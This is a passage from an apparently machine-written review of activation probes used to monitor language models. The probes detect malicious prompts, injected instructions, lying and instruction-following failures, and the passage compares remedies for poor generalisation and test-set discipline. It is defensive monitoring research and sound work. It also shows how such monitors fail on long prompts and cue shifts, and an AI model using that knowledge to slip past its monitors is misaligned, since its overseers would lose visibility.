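so 200 new essays, with both topics equally common at both levels, would be worth slightly more than the original 1,000.

This works only for a cue the researcher has identified. Other remedies are meant to weaken several confounds at once, and their results on data outside the training set vary. The table compares four of them, including a prompt change tested in *Prompted to Discriminate*.

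| Remedy | Study | Measure on new data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More varied sources | Liu and colleagues, on truth | accuracy on new tasks | 54.4% | 69.2% |
| Matched pairs | Kale and Vishwanath, on injected instructions | AUC in new applications | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Crossed design | von Klinski and colleagues, on lying | AUC on new role-play | 0.885 | 0.976 |
| Asking the model to classify | *Prompted to Discriminate*, on malicious prompts | mean AUC on new benchmarks | 0.898 | 0.936 |

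The studies differ in task and starting point, so the sizes of their gains aren't comparable. Matched pairs look weakest here, but they cut false alarms sharply.

A crossed design goes further than matched pairs by including every combination of construct and cue, such as true and false answers that each either obey or disobey an instruction. Choo and colleagues used a version of this design for half of their training data. For each scenario, such as a particular kind of hotel booking, they wrote one request of each of the eight types, so the scenario can't predict the label.

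Crossing works only for the cues that the researcher crosses, and the resulting probe still needs to be tested on new sources. For example, Devbunova's low error rate after crossing evaluation with prompt format came from a random split of the same sources, so it doesn't show how well the probe works on new ones.

### Which sources to add

More varied data help most when the new examples teach the probe something about groups it hasn't seen. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) measured this for three constructs: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instructions. The probes, mainly on Gemma-3-27B, were trained on conversations written by language models and tested on 14 collections of real and constructed conversations.

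Each collection represents one kind of conversation. High-stakes situations, for example, include surgical notes and doctor-patient dialogues. Checkervarty removed the target kind from the training data and measured how much of the improvement in AUC remained. He repeated the experiment with training examples from the same sources as the test collections. The last two columns give the number of generated examples needed to reach half of the total improvement in AUC.

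| Construct | Improvement kept without the target kind, generated data | The same, source data | Examples needed, target kind only | Examples needed, all kinds mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 95% | 95% | 7 | 8 |
| Harmful reply | 90% | 76% | 7 | 18 |
| Following instructions | 67% | 51% | 11 | 117 |

A probe can learn any one kind of conversation from a handful of examples. A probe for high-stakes situations learns nearly as much about that kind from examples of other kinds. But replies can fail to follow instructions in ways that have little in common, such as refusing a harmless question, contradicting a supplied document or repeating an earlier answer, so many examples of one failure don't make up for having none of another.

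Checkervarty offers a rule for estimating how many times more examples a mixed training set needs than a set of the target kind alone:

ratio = 1 + 2(*K* − 1)(1 − *T*)

*K* is the number of kinds, and *T* is the AUC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others. The ratio is 1 if the kinds are interchangeable (*T* = 1) and *K* if training on one kind doesn't help the probe classify the others (*T* = 0.5). For the six kinds of instruction-following data, the rule gives 5.1 on examples from the test sources, close to the measured 4.7. On generated examples it gives 3.0, less than half the measured 6.3.

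All the instruction-following tests and most of the tests for harmful replies pair the same user message with a good and a bad reply. A probe that detects only the topic of the message would have an AUC of 0.5 on them, so topic alone doesn't explain the good scores. However, the tests weren't blind, because the prompts that produced the training conversations described the kinds of conversation in the tests, and separate examples from the test sources determined when training stopped. When the prompts described only the construct, the AUC for following instructions averaged 0.71 with 590 examples, compared with 0.84 when they also described the tests.

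More data may not be enough if the probe combines tokens in an unsuitable way. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on very long ones, where averaging over all the tokens can dilute the signal from a short harmful passage. Using each prompt's highest-scoring tokens instead helped, but the paper reports that broad generalisation required both a suitable type of probe and varied training data.

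### Asking the model before reading the activations

The models that Wang and colleagues probed could recognise harmful requests when asked. Three of them, given a direct question about each prompt, labelled 96.5% to 99.8% of AdvBench and HarmBench correctly, and nearly all of the two harmless datasets. This suggests asking the model the question first and then reading its activations. (Asking doesn't always beat probing. In the study by Choo and colleagues, the models' own answers were only 54% to 69% accurate, far below the probes.)

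Tillman and Mossing had already tried this at OpenAI on a version of GPT-4o in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025). They placed each passage in a prompt with a question, such as whether the passage contained violence, and trained the probe on the activations that followed. This improved accuracy, especially when there was little training data or when the training and test passages differed in language or format.

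*Prompted to Discriminate* looked for the part of the question that helps. After each user message, the researchers added a short instruction to begin the answer by classifying the input as malicious or benign. They held out each of 13 benchmarks in turn on three models, and scored the nine that contain malicious prompts. These are the average changes in AUC, in points, compared with adding nothing:

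| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| A fact about the ocean | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |

The first instruction raised AUC in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and benchmark. The meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well, so most of the improvement in ranking doesn't depend on naming what the probe should detect. Naming it matters more when a monitor must keep false alarms rare. On Llama, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the meaningful labels raised the detection rate by 20 points, while "A" and "B" lowered it by 8.

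These results don't show that the new probes detect harmfulness, and the researchers don't claim that they do. With a probe that relies on the highest-scoring tokens, the fact about the ocean raised Gemma's AUC from 90.8 to 95.3, nearly matching the 95.4 reached with the meaningful instruction. Part of the benefit may come from giving the model more text to process before the probe reads its activations. An instruction is easy to add alongside any change to the training data, but the probe still needs a test on examples whose phrasing suggests the wrong label.

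### Keeping some groups for the end

A held-out group stops being a fair test once it has influenced a repair, even if none of its examples enter the training data. If a researcher tries several useless repairs and picks the one with the best score on that group, it will seem to help by luck alone, just as with choosing a layer by its held-out score. Reading the group's misclassified examples to find a spurious cue also makes the group an unfair test, because the researcher will then fix the problems that happen to occur there.

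A researcher with 12 corpora might use nine to find and fix problems and keep three for a single final test. If the probe fails on those three and the researcher repairs it again, the next final test needs new corpora. The report should list every repair the researcher tried, including those that failed.

If scores vary as much as in the earlier example with nine corpora, the 95% interval around the mean of three corpora is about ±0.37, so a final test on three corpora will mainly detect large failures.

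Kramár and colleagues kept their validation and test data apart in a similar way. They set the probes' thresholds on short prompts and tested the probes on data from different distributions. Very long prompts, known jailbreaks and automated attacks appeared only in the tests.

The same problem arises when many studies share benchmarks. At least seven of the nine malicious benchmarks in *Prompted to Discriminate* were also in *When Benchmarks Lie*. Each probe was tested on a benchmark left out of its training data, but researchers already knew which of these benchmarks were hard and how earlier probes had failed on them.
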